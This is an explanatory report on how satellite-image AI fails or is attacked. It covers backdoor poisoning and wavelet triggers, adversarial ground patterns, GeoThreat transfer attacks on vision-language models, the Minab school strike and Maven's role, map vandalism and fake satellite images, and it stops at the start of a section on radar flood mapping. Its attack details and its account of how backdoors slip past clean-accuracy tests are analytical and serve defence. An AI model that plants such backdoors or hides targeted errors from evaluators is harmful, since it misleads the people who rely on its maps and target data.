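Training adjusts a network's filters until the labels come out right, without anyone writing a rule for what a bridge looks like, so the network can end up relying on any cue that works. For a bridge, the cue could be a narrow strip with water on both sides. For a substation, it could be rows of identical equipment in a fenced yard, and for an airfield, a long pale strip with aircraft near it. A causeway also has water on both sides, so a network relying on that cue could mislabel it as a bridge.

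A classifier gives every class a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of class i, pᵢ is its share, and the sum runs over all classes. If the scores were 2 for bridge, 1 for road and 0 for river, the shares would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent, and the label would be "bridge". An error is a wrong label for the whole picture, such as "river" for a scene with a bridge in it. Errors can also occur without an attack, because a classifier can only assign the classes it has. UC Merced, a land-use dataset that many of the experiments use, includes runways and overpasses but no substations, so a model trained on it will mislabel a substation.

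A detector produces many candidate boxes, each with a label and a confidence, and discards those whose confidence is below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the confidence for an airfield falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the detector drops the airfield from its output. A detector can also draw a box around nothing, give a box the wrong label or put it in the wrong place. Evaluators judge position by dividing the area the box shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover. A box that covers 60 metres of a 100-metre bridge but otherwise fits it scores 0.6, and evaluators often accept anything above 0.5.

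A segmentation model scores the classes separately for every pixel, so it can mislabel part of an object. At half a metre per pixel, a bridge 100 metres long and 20 metres wide takes up 8,000 pixels. If the model labels a five-metre-wide strip across the middle as water, only 400 of those pixels are wrong, but a routing program that uses the map will treat the bridge as two dead ends. The same number of wrong pixels along the edges would probably not change the route.

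### Backdoors in satellite classifiers

*Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi, 2022) says Brewer and two colleagues were the first to plant backdoors in models for satellite images. One of the two datasets Brewer's team used, UC Merced, has 2,100 aerial images in 21 classes. The other has satellite images of roads in Virginia, with each road's quality labelled high, middle or low according to how much a phone shook in a vehicle driving along it. Without an attack, the team's model graded these roads with up to 80 per cent accuracy.

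The trigger was a small, plainly visible shape. Attack success ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending strongly on which classes the attack targeted and on features common in satellite images. One possible reason is that overhead scenes contain many simple bright shapes, such as roofs and road markings, so a model can have trouble recognising another as the trigger. Because success varied so widely, a defender who finds no weakness in one pair of classes has learned little about the other pairs.

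Dräger and colleagues repeated this attack alongside their own, with 30 per cent of the training images poisoned. Their method uses a wavelet transform to separate an image's broad areas of light and dark from fine detail such as edges, then hides the trigger in the broad areas. A poisoned image therefore looks slightly different overall instead of having a visible patch. They tested the method on two classification datasets, UC Merced and AID (10,000 images in 30 classes, including airports, bridges and ports), and on two segmentation datasets covering Zurich and the German town of Vaihingen.

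The table gives their results in per cent for two common networks, ResNet18 for classification and U-Net for segmentation. Attack success is the share of triggered images, or of pixels in them, that the model got wrong.

| | Clean score, no poisoning | Clean score, Brewer's attack | Attack success, Brewer's attack | Clean score, wavelet attack | Attack success, wavelet attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
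| **UC Merced** | 95.7 | 83.7 | 45.1 | 92.2 | 73.3 |
| **AID** | 94.7 | 93.1 | 93.6 | 91.7 | 96.2 |
| **Vaihingen** | 83.0 | 54.8 | 37.5 | 81.1 | 85.9 |
| **Zurich** | 77.1 | 74.0 | 11.2 | 75.2 | 87.4 |

The clean score is clean accuracy for the first two datasets and the mean F1 score across all classes for the other two. F1 reflects both omission and commission errors. For each class, it is 2PU / (P + U), where P is producer's accuracy and U is user's accuracy.

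Depending on which of the 16 classifiers was used, the wavelet attack succeeded on 67 to 93 per cent of triggered UC Merced images and on 93 to 99 per cent of triggered AID images. In the Zurich maps, poisoned models labelled water as railway.

These rates count every wrong answer, including errors the model would have made anyway. A segmentation model that normally gets 11 per cent of pixels wrong would score 11 per cent without any attack. The low figure for Brewer's method on Zurich may therefore reflect only ordinary errors and no working backdoor.

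The attack also affected every class at once. Dräger and colleagues gave each poisoned image the label of the next class on the list, so if the classes are in alphabetical order, a poisoned airport image in AID is labeled bare land. The results show that a model can learn such a rule, but hiding a single type of site would need a different design, and the results don't show how often that would succeed.

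A more practical objection is that the wrong labels are easy to find. Thirty per cent of the training set is 315 images for UC Merced and 1,500 for AID. A person who compared 20 random training images with their labels would have a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing at least one poisoned image, and an airport labelled as bare land is hard to overlook, however faint the trigger. Poisoning on this scale seems realistic mainly where nobody checks the labels, or where a supplier trains the model and delivers only the weights.

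Poisoning fewer training images makes the attack harder to find but generally weaker. It also does less damage to the model's accuracy on clean images. With a faint version of the trigger, accuracy on clean UC Merced images was about 92 per cent when a tenth of the training set was poisoned, and about 63 per cent when four tenths were.

Lanier, Dhakal and colleagues (2023), in *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery*, tried to plant a backdoor without any false labels. They trained a model to say whether an image of Shanghai contained a building, and added a pattern only to training images that had none. They wanted the model to associate the pattern with empty land and then overlook a building with the pattern on its roof. To imitate a physical object, they used a program to find the roofs in the test images and keep the pattern inside them.

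They conclude that this type of attack is weak, though their results are preliminary and concern one kind of model. The wavelet attack achieved its high success rates in experiments where the attacker could change both images and labels. An attacker who can only place objects where a satellite will photograph them, and has no control over the labels, has much less influence.

### Why clean accuracy hides targeted errors

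*BadNets* (2017), an early study of backdoors, planted them in a model that recognised US traffic signs. It found neurons in the model's last convolutional layer that became active if and only if the trigger was in the image. Ordinary tests miss backdoors because, if none of the test images contains the trigger, those neurons stay inactive and the test gives no information about what they do.

*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) likewise describes backdoored models as keeping their performance until a trigger appears. This is only roughly true for satellite images. In experiments by Dräger and colleagues, the wavelet attack lowered accuracy on UC Merced images without the trigger by 2 to 14 percentage points, depending on the network. On AID, the loss was at most about 5 points, and one network had none.

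An evaluator would notice a loss of three or four points by comparing the model with a clean copy, but usually doesn't have one. An agency that downloads a poisoned ResNet18 sees it score 92 per cent on UC Merced, a respectable result, and cannot know that the figure should have been 96.

Errors at a few chosen sites are harder still to see, just as one edited fact hardly changes a language model's benchmark score. If someone has made a model wrong about five of the 10,000 sites it labels, its accuracy falls by at most 0.05 percentage points. The ordinary uncertainty of the score is larger. For a model with an accuracy of p, tested on n random sites, the standard error is

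√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.95 and n = 10,000, this comes to 0.22 points, more than four times the damage. If the evaluator checks a random 1,000 of the 10,000 sites, the sample also has a 59 per cent chance of containing none of the five.

Separate scores for each class help somewhat. If the five sites are among 200 bridges, the score for bridges falls by 2.5 points, but with so few bridges the standard error is 1.5 points, so the drop could still be due to chance. Errors are diluted even more in a segmentation map, where the 8,000 pixels of the bridge described above make up 0.03 per cent of an image that covers a square 2.5 kilometres on a side.

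Large errors on rare classes can go unnoticed even without an attacker, as with the destroyed buildings in the invented town of 1,000. In Brewer's road dataset, 47,557 of the 53,686 images show high-quality roads and only 712 show low-quality ones, so Brewer limited high-quality roads to half the test set and split the rest between the other two grades. Rebalancing the test set also exposes targeted errors if the evaluator can guess which class an attacker would choose, but it won't reveal a backdoor unless the test images include the trigger.

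Brewer found that existing methods for detecting a backdoor inside a model were generally ineffective against this type of attack on satellite images.

### Changing the image instead of the model

An attacker can create an adversarial example without access to the training data. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*, write it as x + δ, where x is the original image and δ is a change no larger than a chosen limit. A targeted attack is harder than one that can produce any wrong label, because it has to produce a particular one, such as "park" for a hospital.

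The change can be very faint because its effect adds up over many pixels. A colour image 224 pixels on a side consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose, to simplify, that the difference between the scores for "bridge" and "road" is a weighted sum of these numbers, and that the weights average 0.001, ignoring sign. If someone shifts every number by 1 per cent of its range, each in the direction that favours "road", the difference changes by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.5. In the earlier example "bridge" led "road" by 1, so the label changes to "road", although a person would see almost the same picture. Real networks are more complex than a weighted sum, but they often respond to small changes in a similar way.

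To work out which way to change each pixel, the attacker needs to know how the scores depend on the image. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and can calculate this. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's outputs, or develops the attack on a different model and hopes it also works on the target.

White-box attacks on digital images are very effective. Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, tested a range of classifiers on AID, and one of their attacks reduced every model's accuracy to below 0.05 per cent. Lanier and colleagues attacked a classifier that recognised buildings in Rio de Janeiro with 92 per cent accuracy. One of their methods always succeeds because it keeps changing an image until the label is wrong, which takes nearly four minutes per image on average.

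These results apply to an attacker who has a copy of the model and can edit the image file after the satellite has recorded it. Weather and viewing angle don't affect this kind of attack, because nothing on the ground changes. The hard part is getting into the archive or the delivery system, and anyone who managed that could also replace the whole image.

### From the 2018 demonstration to patterns on the ground

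An attacker can also change the place being photographed instead of the image file. Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018) designed *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* with such an attack in mind, and believed it was the first published study of adversarial examples for visible-light satellite images. They added an opaque square of coloured tiles to the centre of existing images, scaling it to the size it would have had in reality, but did not put anything on the ground.

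One study tested attacks on images from Functional Map of the World, a dataset that labels buildings and land by purpose and often shows the same place on several dates. The test covered 66 places with at least eight usable images each. The attacker had full knowledge of the classifier and tried to make it label each scene as a crop field, a hospital, an office building or a park.

A square designed from a single image of the place made the classifier give the intended label in 11.9 per cent of cases when it was 30 metres on a side and 19.2 per cent when it was 50 metres. Designing the square from four images raised these rates to 31.3 and 53.1 per cent. The classifier gave a wrong label of any kind more often, in up to 67.3 per cent of cases, perhaps partly because a large opaque square covers features the classifier uses.

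These rates may overstate how well the attack would work on a later pass. Czaja and colleagues measured success over the whole sequence of images, which seems to include those used to design the attack. If the attack worked only on the one image used to design it, the success rate over a sequence of eight would be 12.5 per cent, slightly more than the smallest square achieved.

Repeat satellite passes are a serious obstacle for the attacker. A satellite returns every few days, and by then the light, haze and vegetation may have changed. In one example, a square made the classifier label a helipad as an office building, but the classifier correctly labeled a second, very similar image of the same helipad with the same square. An analyst who compared the two results would have reason to check the images again.

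Czaja and colleagues also left out difficult conditions by using only images with little cloud, a high sun and a fairly steep view, and by treating the ground as flat. A real square on a roof would lie at an angle in some images and in shadow in others. They also point out that where a sensor records more than visible light, the attacker is limited to values that real materials can reflect.

Resolution may be the largest problem. The attack's success depended on how many pixels the square covered, and it did worse on large scenes such as stadiums and shopping malls, where each pixel covers more ground. At half a metre per pixel, a square 50 metres on a side covers 10,000 pixels. At the 30-metre resolution of Prithvi's images, it covers fewer than three, so a detailed pattern would be almost entirely lost. The square would also be a third the size of a football pitch, and a person looking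 at a sharp image would probably notice it.

Infrastructure gives an attacker one advantage because it stays in place. Satellite orbits and viewing angles are largely predictable, and an attacker can collect many old images of a substation before designing a pattern for it. The attack improved when the pattern was designed from four images instead of one, which suggests that this preparation helps.

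Tests with printed patterns have concentrated on objects smaller than infrastructure. Lanier and colleagues cite an earlier study of physical attacks on the detection of cars from above, and another that digitally simulated camouflage patches in military scenes. Cars are convenient to test because one printed sheet can cover much of the roof. Covering the same share of a bridge or an airfield would take far more material, so success with cars is weak evidence that these attacks would work on infrastructure.

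Mei and colleagues add that the faint changes used in digital attacks don't work in the physical world, because they cover the whole image and are too weak for a camera to record. Physical attacks therefore need strong, local patterns, which people can see.

One benchmark of object detectors tested attack patterns placed on the targets and beside them. YOLOv5 and YOLOv3 did best on clean images and came first or second in most tests with simulated noise, fog, rain and snow. When the patterns lay beside the targets, neither was among the five best, and the older Faster R-CNN came first. Choosing a detector by its accuracy on clean images and in bad weather would therefore have missed the one that best resisted this attack.

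### GeoThreat and attacks on unseen models

An attacker seldom has a copy of the model, so it matters whether an adversarial example made with one model also works on another. Xu and colleagues review experiments in which images designed to fool AlexNet, an early network, also reduced the accuracy of deeper networks, though the effect varied and was smaller in the deeper ones. Targeted attacks transferred less well, and in 2022 Xu and colleagues called improving their transfer an open problem.

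*GeoThreat*, from July 2026, reports considerable progress in attacking models that the attacker does not have, using a method of the same name. It attacks vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. To make such a model describe a residential area as a car park, the attacker starts with a real picture of a car park. The method then adjusts the residential image until other models, which the attacker does have, represent it in much the same way as the car park picture. It compares the two images as wholes and also matches their most important parts.

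The stand-ins were five versions of CLIP, an openly available model that relates images to text. Because the method has to fool all five at once, the altered image is less likely to depend on a quirk of just one. The developers made 500 pairs of images from UC Merced and SIRI-WHU, another land-use dataset, and asked each victim model for one-sentence descriptions. An attack counted as successful if a language model rated the victim's descriptions of the altered image and the target above 0.5 for similarity. Unaltered images never passed this test.

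The table gives the success rates in per cent, by the dataset that supplied the target images.

| Victim model | SIRI-WHU targets | UC Merced targets |
|---|---|---|
| **InstructBLIP** | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| **LLaVA-1.5-7B** | 73.2 | 80.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-VL-7B** | 78.6 | 83.0 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 50.0 | 70.6 |
| **GeoChat** | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| **TeoChat** | 70.8 | 72.6 |

The first three are general models with public weights, GPT-5-mini is a commercial OpenAI model, and the last two specialise in satellite and aerial images. The best of the eight older methods compared reached only 29.6 and 39.4 per cent on GPT-5-mini.

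Some of the victim models probably share a good deal with the stand-ins, because vision-language models typically start from a pre-trained image encoder and CLIP is a common choice. The commercial model is a better test of transfer, and the attack succeeded least often against it in both columns. Even so, getting half or more of the descriptions to match a chosen target, without access to the model, is a strong result. GPT-5-mini dates from 2025, and newer models may do better or worse.

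In a second test the developers asked the models for a scene category instead of a description, using ten pairs of classes from AID. GeoThreat again had the highest success rate on every model tested. In one example the attacked models classified a beach as a port, and a map of the pixels that influenced their answer showed a shift from the shoreline to the open water.

The developers conclude from this test that the two specialised models, GeoChat and TeoChat, are more vulnerable. On the descriptions, however, they resisted better than InstructBLIP and Qwen in both columns. Specialised training doesn't seem to protect a model, but the evidence that it increases vulnerability is mixed.

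GeoThreat's choice of images limits what it shows about infrastructure. Making a model mistake homes for a car park changes the land use it reports for a small, low-resolution picture. Checking whether a particular substation has lost a transformer requires a much finer distinction, and GeoThreat didn't test whether the method can change one object in the description and leave the rest intact. Its examples are also purely digital, so an attacker would have to alter the file between the satellite and the model. That may be easier with a chatbot than with a satellite archive, because users often upload images they found elsewhere.

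### Evidence from working systems

All of these attacks are experiments, and none of the studies reports one against a working mapping or intelligence service. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) treats attacks on AI analysis of satellite images as an emerging military threat. For attacks on image models, it cites research papers, including those by Brewer, Czaja and Dräger. It also cites field reports, including two from 2023 about electromagnetic interference over Crimea. Such interference disturbs the signal before an image is formed and doesn't exploit anything a model has learned.

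It is uncertain whether anyone has used a backdoor or an adversarial example against an operational system. The lack of a published case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Military and commercial operators have reasons to keep quiet, and a missed substation looks the same whether an attacker or an ordinary weakness caused it. However, attackers have simpler options, such as a camouflage net, which hides equipment from people as well as models and requires no knowledge of the software.

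## Sound models with false inputs: outdated records, vandalised maps and fabricated satellite images

A system can give a wrong answer because its records are false, even if nobody has altered the model or the images. If a database lists a school as a barracks, a program that reads the database correctly will return "barracks". False records have reached working systems, and in one case more than 100 children died.

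### Why tests of the model miss the error

A test gives a model an input and compares the output with a known answer. This measures how well the model handles its inputs, but not whether those inputs are true. If the model reads a false database entry, an engineer could compare the weights with the original file, search for backdoors and measure clean accuracy without finding a problem, because the fault is in the database rather than the model.

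Suppose a system answers questions about what stands at a site by looking up a record. Let a be the share of answers that match the record and q the share of records that match the ground. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, and a misread record hardly ever gives the truth by luck, the share of true answers is about

a × q

With a = 0.99 and q = 0.95, this is about 94 per cent, or 60 wrong answers in every 1,000. A perfect model would still give 50.

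An evaluator may never see those 50. If the answer key comes from the same database, it contains the same outdated entry, and the system scores 99 per cent. A better system that checked a recent photograph and answered "school" would lose a mark. Only evidence from outside the database, such as a new image, a visit or a telephone directory, can reveal the error.

Outdated records are also unlikely to be spread evenly. They are concentrated where land changes use, so a high average q can hide a much lower one among former bases. A database search for all military sites will also return former ones still labelled as military.

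### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by the Los Angeles Times, reports that they killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an earlier count of at least 168 dead from UN and Iranian officials.

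The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Most of the details come from officials involved in it who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Many later articles retell the same interviews, so their agreement adds little evidence.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), on land that was once inside the IRGC's compound. Livingstone cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images in which a wall separating the two first appears between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg concluded from commercial images that the walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. This information was publicly available, and Albergotti (2026) notes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Reuters found the school in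 Iranian business listings.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders, and the database continued to list the site as an IRGC facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry.

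The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. According to The Decoder, target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, so the Minab entry was probably not an exception.

Reports about the images that reviewers used are not quite consistent. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials relied on satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But a seven-year-old image would date from early 2019, after the walls and the playground had appeared in commercial pictures. The image may have been older than reported, or too coarse, or the reviewers may have looked at a school and not recognised it. A newer image would have helped if the one they used was too old, but perhaps not if they failed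 to recognise the school.

### The review before the strike

Minab was what the military calls a deliberate target, meaning planners selected it in advance. Albergotti describes the usual procedure, based on interviews with former military leaders. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a target list that has grown over decades and is vetted by military lawyers. Human reviewers check each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images for changes. Nobody has said publicly whether they asked for this at Minab.

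A further, optional step called target vetting checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but that it remains unclear whether vetting took place.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The New Indian Express reports that negotiations collapsed shortly before the war, leaving planners only days to assess and approve the targets. Officials told Bloomberg that preparing lists of proposed targets now took several minutes, whereas it had taken staff hours in past conflicts.

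There would probably still have been time for a basic check. If one person needed ten minutes to find a recent image of a site and search for its name, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one working day for 21 people. Ten minutes is a guess, and many sites would need longer, but it might have been enough for the school in Minab.

Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all normally examine a target, but the number of reviewers offered less protection than it seems to. Suppose five people review a site and each has an even chance of noticing that its label is out of date. If they work from separate evidence, the chance that all five miss it is one in 32, but if they all read the same entry and none looks further, they will all miss it. The Free Press Journal reports that investigators found that the people involved were highly confident in the IRGC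 label, as one would expect if each stage took the label from the one before.

The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which map the civilian surroundings of a target and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it, might have looked at different evidence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. No team member reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and Bloomberg says it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

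### The role of the Maven system

The Maven Smart System came between the raw intelligence and the final reviews. This Palantir software combines more than 150 data inputs and helps staff plan strikes. Officials say Minab was entered into Maven with its old label, along with other potential targets, and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

Those officials partly blame over-reliance on AI for what followed. They say some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for checking the intelligence or the data behind it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the error. Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract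 says. According to another person, Palantir added automated re-checking of the intelligence behind a target after the strike.

Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign gave Albergotti a different explanation in March. They blamed the people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite photographs for failing to recognise the changes or add the school to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at the images or an internet search could have prevented it.

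These explanations mostly concern different stages, and all of them could be true. People let the entry go out of date years before Maven received it. Other people then relied on a system to catch such entries, though Palantir says the system was not meant to do that. Palantir's statement may be accurate about the contract, but it doesn't settle whether the screen gave users any reason to doubt the label.

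Albergotti's argument about what AI would have done is weaker. Image-comparison software might well have detected a new wall, but software that includes AI did handle the site, and no published account describes it producing a warning. Whether AI helps depends on what people set it to check. Albergotti's article appeared six months before Bloomberg published the officials' account of over-reliance, so he could not respond to it. The evidence for over-reliance is also limited, because it consists of officials' descriptions, and no published log or interview shows a particular person accepting the Minab label because Maven had displayed it.

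Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, in Maven. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents, and says the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets instead of fixed ones already on a list. Neither account shows that a language model chose or assessed the school, and The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack it.

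Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, told Congress in May that the school was "located on an active" IRGC cruise missile base, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. His description seems to challenge the idea that the record was outdated. The base next door may well have been active, but this would not make the walled-off school part of it. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which makes it less likely that missiles aimed at the base went astray.

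If the officials' account is right, Minab is an integrity failure in the wider sense, with no sign that anyone tampered with the record or the software. The case also doesn't show that a model misread an image, so it isn't evidence about the accuracy of image models.

### What the inquiries have and have not released

*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial military inquiry had found by 5 March that US forces were probably responsible for the strike. A full investigation began the same month. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike. Senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded the findings on 13 July. The next day President Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody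 would ever be able to say what had happened.

The UN mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had not met its obligation to make every possible check on whether the school was a military target. Hindustan Times notes that the report is not binding, though prosecutors could eventually use it in international courts.

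Officials said the Pentagon's own report had by then been nearly complete for several months. In October, advisers to Hegseth told some staff that it would come out after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force its release. The House version would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it.

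The elections did not bring immediate publication. 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news report from 22 November that draws partly on The Atlantic, reports that the causes of the strike have still not been named. Democrats have signalled that they will investigate the handling of the war when they take control of both houses next year, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Faces Questions Over Kuwait Strike That Killed Six US Troops*.

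The public therefore still does not know which image the last reviewers saw, whether anyone vetted the intelligence, what Maven displayed about the site, or how it came to rank the school among the first day's targets. The answers would show whether the system hid the record's age or its users ignored it.

### How a false edit spreads through maps

People can also falsify records on purpose. OpenStreetMap is a free map of the world that anyone with an account can edit, and many companies build their own maps on it. An edit enters the public database within minutes. A company that supplies maps to apps periodically copies the database, checks the changes, combines them with other data and draws the map. The apps then load this map, and some phones store a copy.

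A company that uses a copy of OpenStreetMap also has to copy any corrections. If it copies the database in the hour before volunteers undo a false edit, the error can appear in its products long after it has gone from OpenStreetMap. Someone who then checks OpenStreetMap for the source of the error will see only the corrected version.

On 30 August 2018, users of Snapchat and several other apps saw an antisemitic name on the map where "New York City" should have been. The apps took their maps from Mapbox, which used OpenStreetMap data. By contemporary accounts, OpenStreetMap's volunteers had removed the name from their database earlier that month. Mapbox said that its automated check had flagged the edit, but a human reviewer had then let it through by mistake.

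The New York edit put a deliberately false place name into the reference data of working products. The incident did not involve a language or image model giving a wrong answer. A chatbot that looks up place names in the same data could have repeated the false one, though this is an inference from how such systems work.

Vandalism detection generally combines automatic flags with human review. Software can check how old the account is, how many objects an edit deletes, and whether the edit renames something important. OpenStreetMap contributors use OSMCha to filter recent edits and inspect suspicious ones. A classifier can also learn from past edits that volunteers reversed.

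Reviewers have a difficult job because vandalism is a small share of all edits. In a hypothetical example, one edit in 1,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 90 per cent of these but also flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of a million edits, it flags 900 malicious ones and 19,980 harmless ones. A reviewer would have to approve about 22 edits for every one that needed rejecting, and after a few hours might approve a malicious one by mistake. This makes Mapbox's explanation easy to believe.

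Another weakness of training a detector on reversed edits is that it learns to recognise the vandalism that people noticed. An obscene city name attracts attention at once, but a fictitious footbridge across a remote river may stay on the map for years, and the training data will then count it as a good edit. The errors most likely to misdirect a relief truck are therefore probably among the hardest for such a detector to learn.

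### Fabricated satellite images

In March 2026 the Tehran Times, an English-language daily aligned with the Iranian state, posted two satellite images on X that supposedly showed American radar equipment at a base in Qatar before and after its complete destruction. The second image got millions of views. The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* reports that researchers found it was an AI-altered version of a 2025 Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain.

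A row of parked cars helped to expose the altered satellite image, because the cars were in identical positions in the authentic one. People who edit an old image to add damage tend to leave such details unchanged, but a new image taken after an attack would be unlikely to show every car in the same place. The check works only if the investigator can find the original image, which is easier when it is on Google Earth.

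Another fake from the same war purported to show that American and Israeli jets had bombed an aircraft painted on the ground, while Iran had moved the real planes elsewhere. Its embedded coordinates were gibberish, and the news agency AFP detected a hidden watermark from Google's AI tools in it. Brady Africk, who researches open-source intelligence, told AFP that some manipulated images are made without AI, by people who paste signs of damage onto real pictures by hand.

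On 30 July 2026 Google made fabricated satellite images much easier to produce by adding an experimental feature to Google Earth. Users could zoom in on a place, type a description and get a generated satellite picture of it. Google suggested uses such as property plans and a reconstruction of Pompeii before the eruption. Matt Korda, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), used it to put a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one. Within hours, other researchers had made pictures of bomb craters, fires, mass protests and large groups of refugees.

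Google replied that it blocked harmful topics and that every generated image carried a watermark its own tools could read. Korda says researchers quickly disproved the claim about the tools, and argues that few people who come across a picture online would check it anyway. Brumfiel (2026), in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, reports that journalists, human rights advocates and analysts had reacted with horror. On 31 July, a day after the launch, Google announced that it was temporarily withdrawing the feature while it worked on stronger safeguards.

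The researchers' pictures showed what the tool could do, but they are not evidence that anyone used it to deceive people during the day it was available. The Tehran Times image is a real case of deception, regardless of who altered it.

### Deceiving people and corrupting a model's inputs

All of these images were aimed at human readers. No one has reported that a fabricated image from any of the 2026 episodes reached a geographic model and caused it to give a wrong output. The Tehran Times picture had a large audience on social media, but a damage-mapping service that takes its images directly from a satellite operator would never have received it.

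Korda doesn't expect fake images on their own to start wars or influence the choice of targets. He worries more about panic, confusion and quick changes in public opinion. His view seems reasonable for military systems, which have their own sources of imagery. Commercial operators can also check fake images against real ones. When pictures circulated of a burning terminal at Niamey airport in Niger, the satellite company Vantor helped confirm they were false by using its own images.

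Fabricated images can reach less protected systems more easily. A user can upload one to a chatbot and ask what it shows, and a chatbot that searches the web may retrieve the false caption along with the picture. Even a model that describes the pixels perfectly would then report destruction that never happened. Signed imagery might help where a system checks the signature. A fake could also enter indirectly by convincing an analyst to update a database, and a later program would treat that entry like any other. Both routes are plausible, but neither is documented in these incidents.

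Interference with the sensor, as over Crimea, is closer to a corrupted input. To show that such interference caused a model's error, an investigator would need the file the model received, the model's output, and independent evidence of what was on the ground at the time.

Fabricated images could also make outdated records harder to correct. Authentic commercial satellite images showed that the Minab site had become a school. Korda imagines a government that bombs a school and then generates a competing image showing suspicious tunnels beneath the building. If people learn to distrust satellite images in general, they may no longer correct a false record when a true image contradicts it.

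## How disaster mapping misses affected areas

A damage map can leave out a destroyed house even when its inputs are accurate and nobody has tampered with the model. In published tests this happens so often that errors caused by an attacker could be hard to find among the ordinary ones.

### From two images to a damage grade

To map damage, analysts usually start with two images of the same place, one taken before the disaster and one after. They take each building's outline, or footprint, from the earlier image or an existing inventory, because a collapsed building may have no clear outline in the later image. A model then compares the images and gives each footprint a damage grade. A building without a footprint gets no grade, however badly damaged it is.

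Most research uses the dataset that Gupta and colleagues described in *xBD* (2019). It has about 850,000 building footprints from 19 events, including earthquakes, floods, wildfires and storms. Each pixel in its images covers 0.3 to 0.8 metres. Human annotators graded the damage to each building on the Joint Damage Scale.

| Grade | What the image shows |
|---|---|
| **0, no damage** | No sign of water, burning, or damage to the structure or roof covering |
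| **1, minor damage** | A partly burnt building, water around it, a volcanic flow nearby, missing pieces of roof, or visible cracks |
| **2, major damage** | A partly collapsed wall or roof, a volcanic flow reaching the building, or water or mud surrounding it |
| **3, destroyed** | A scorched or completely collapsed building, one that water or mud partly or wholly covers, or one that has gone |

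The two middle grades are hard to distinguish for floods because both definitions include water around the building, so two careful annotators could grade the same house differently. The scale also depends on what is visible from above. An earthquake can crush a ground floor and leave the roof intact, and the image may then show nothing that counts as damage.

Combining pixel predictions into one grade per building can cause further omissions. Many models estimate the probability of each damage grade for every pixel. These probabilities are usually averaged over the building's footprint, and the building gets the grade with the highest average. Suppose the averages for a house are 40 per cent for no damage, 15 for minor, 20 for major and 25 for destroyed. The map will show the house as undamaged, although its estimated probability of some damage is 60 per cent.

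### Outlining floods from radar

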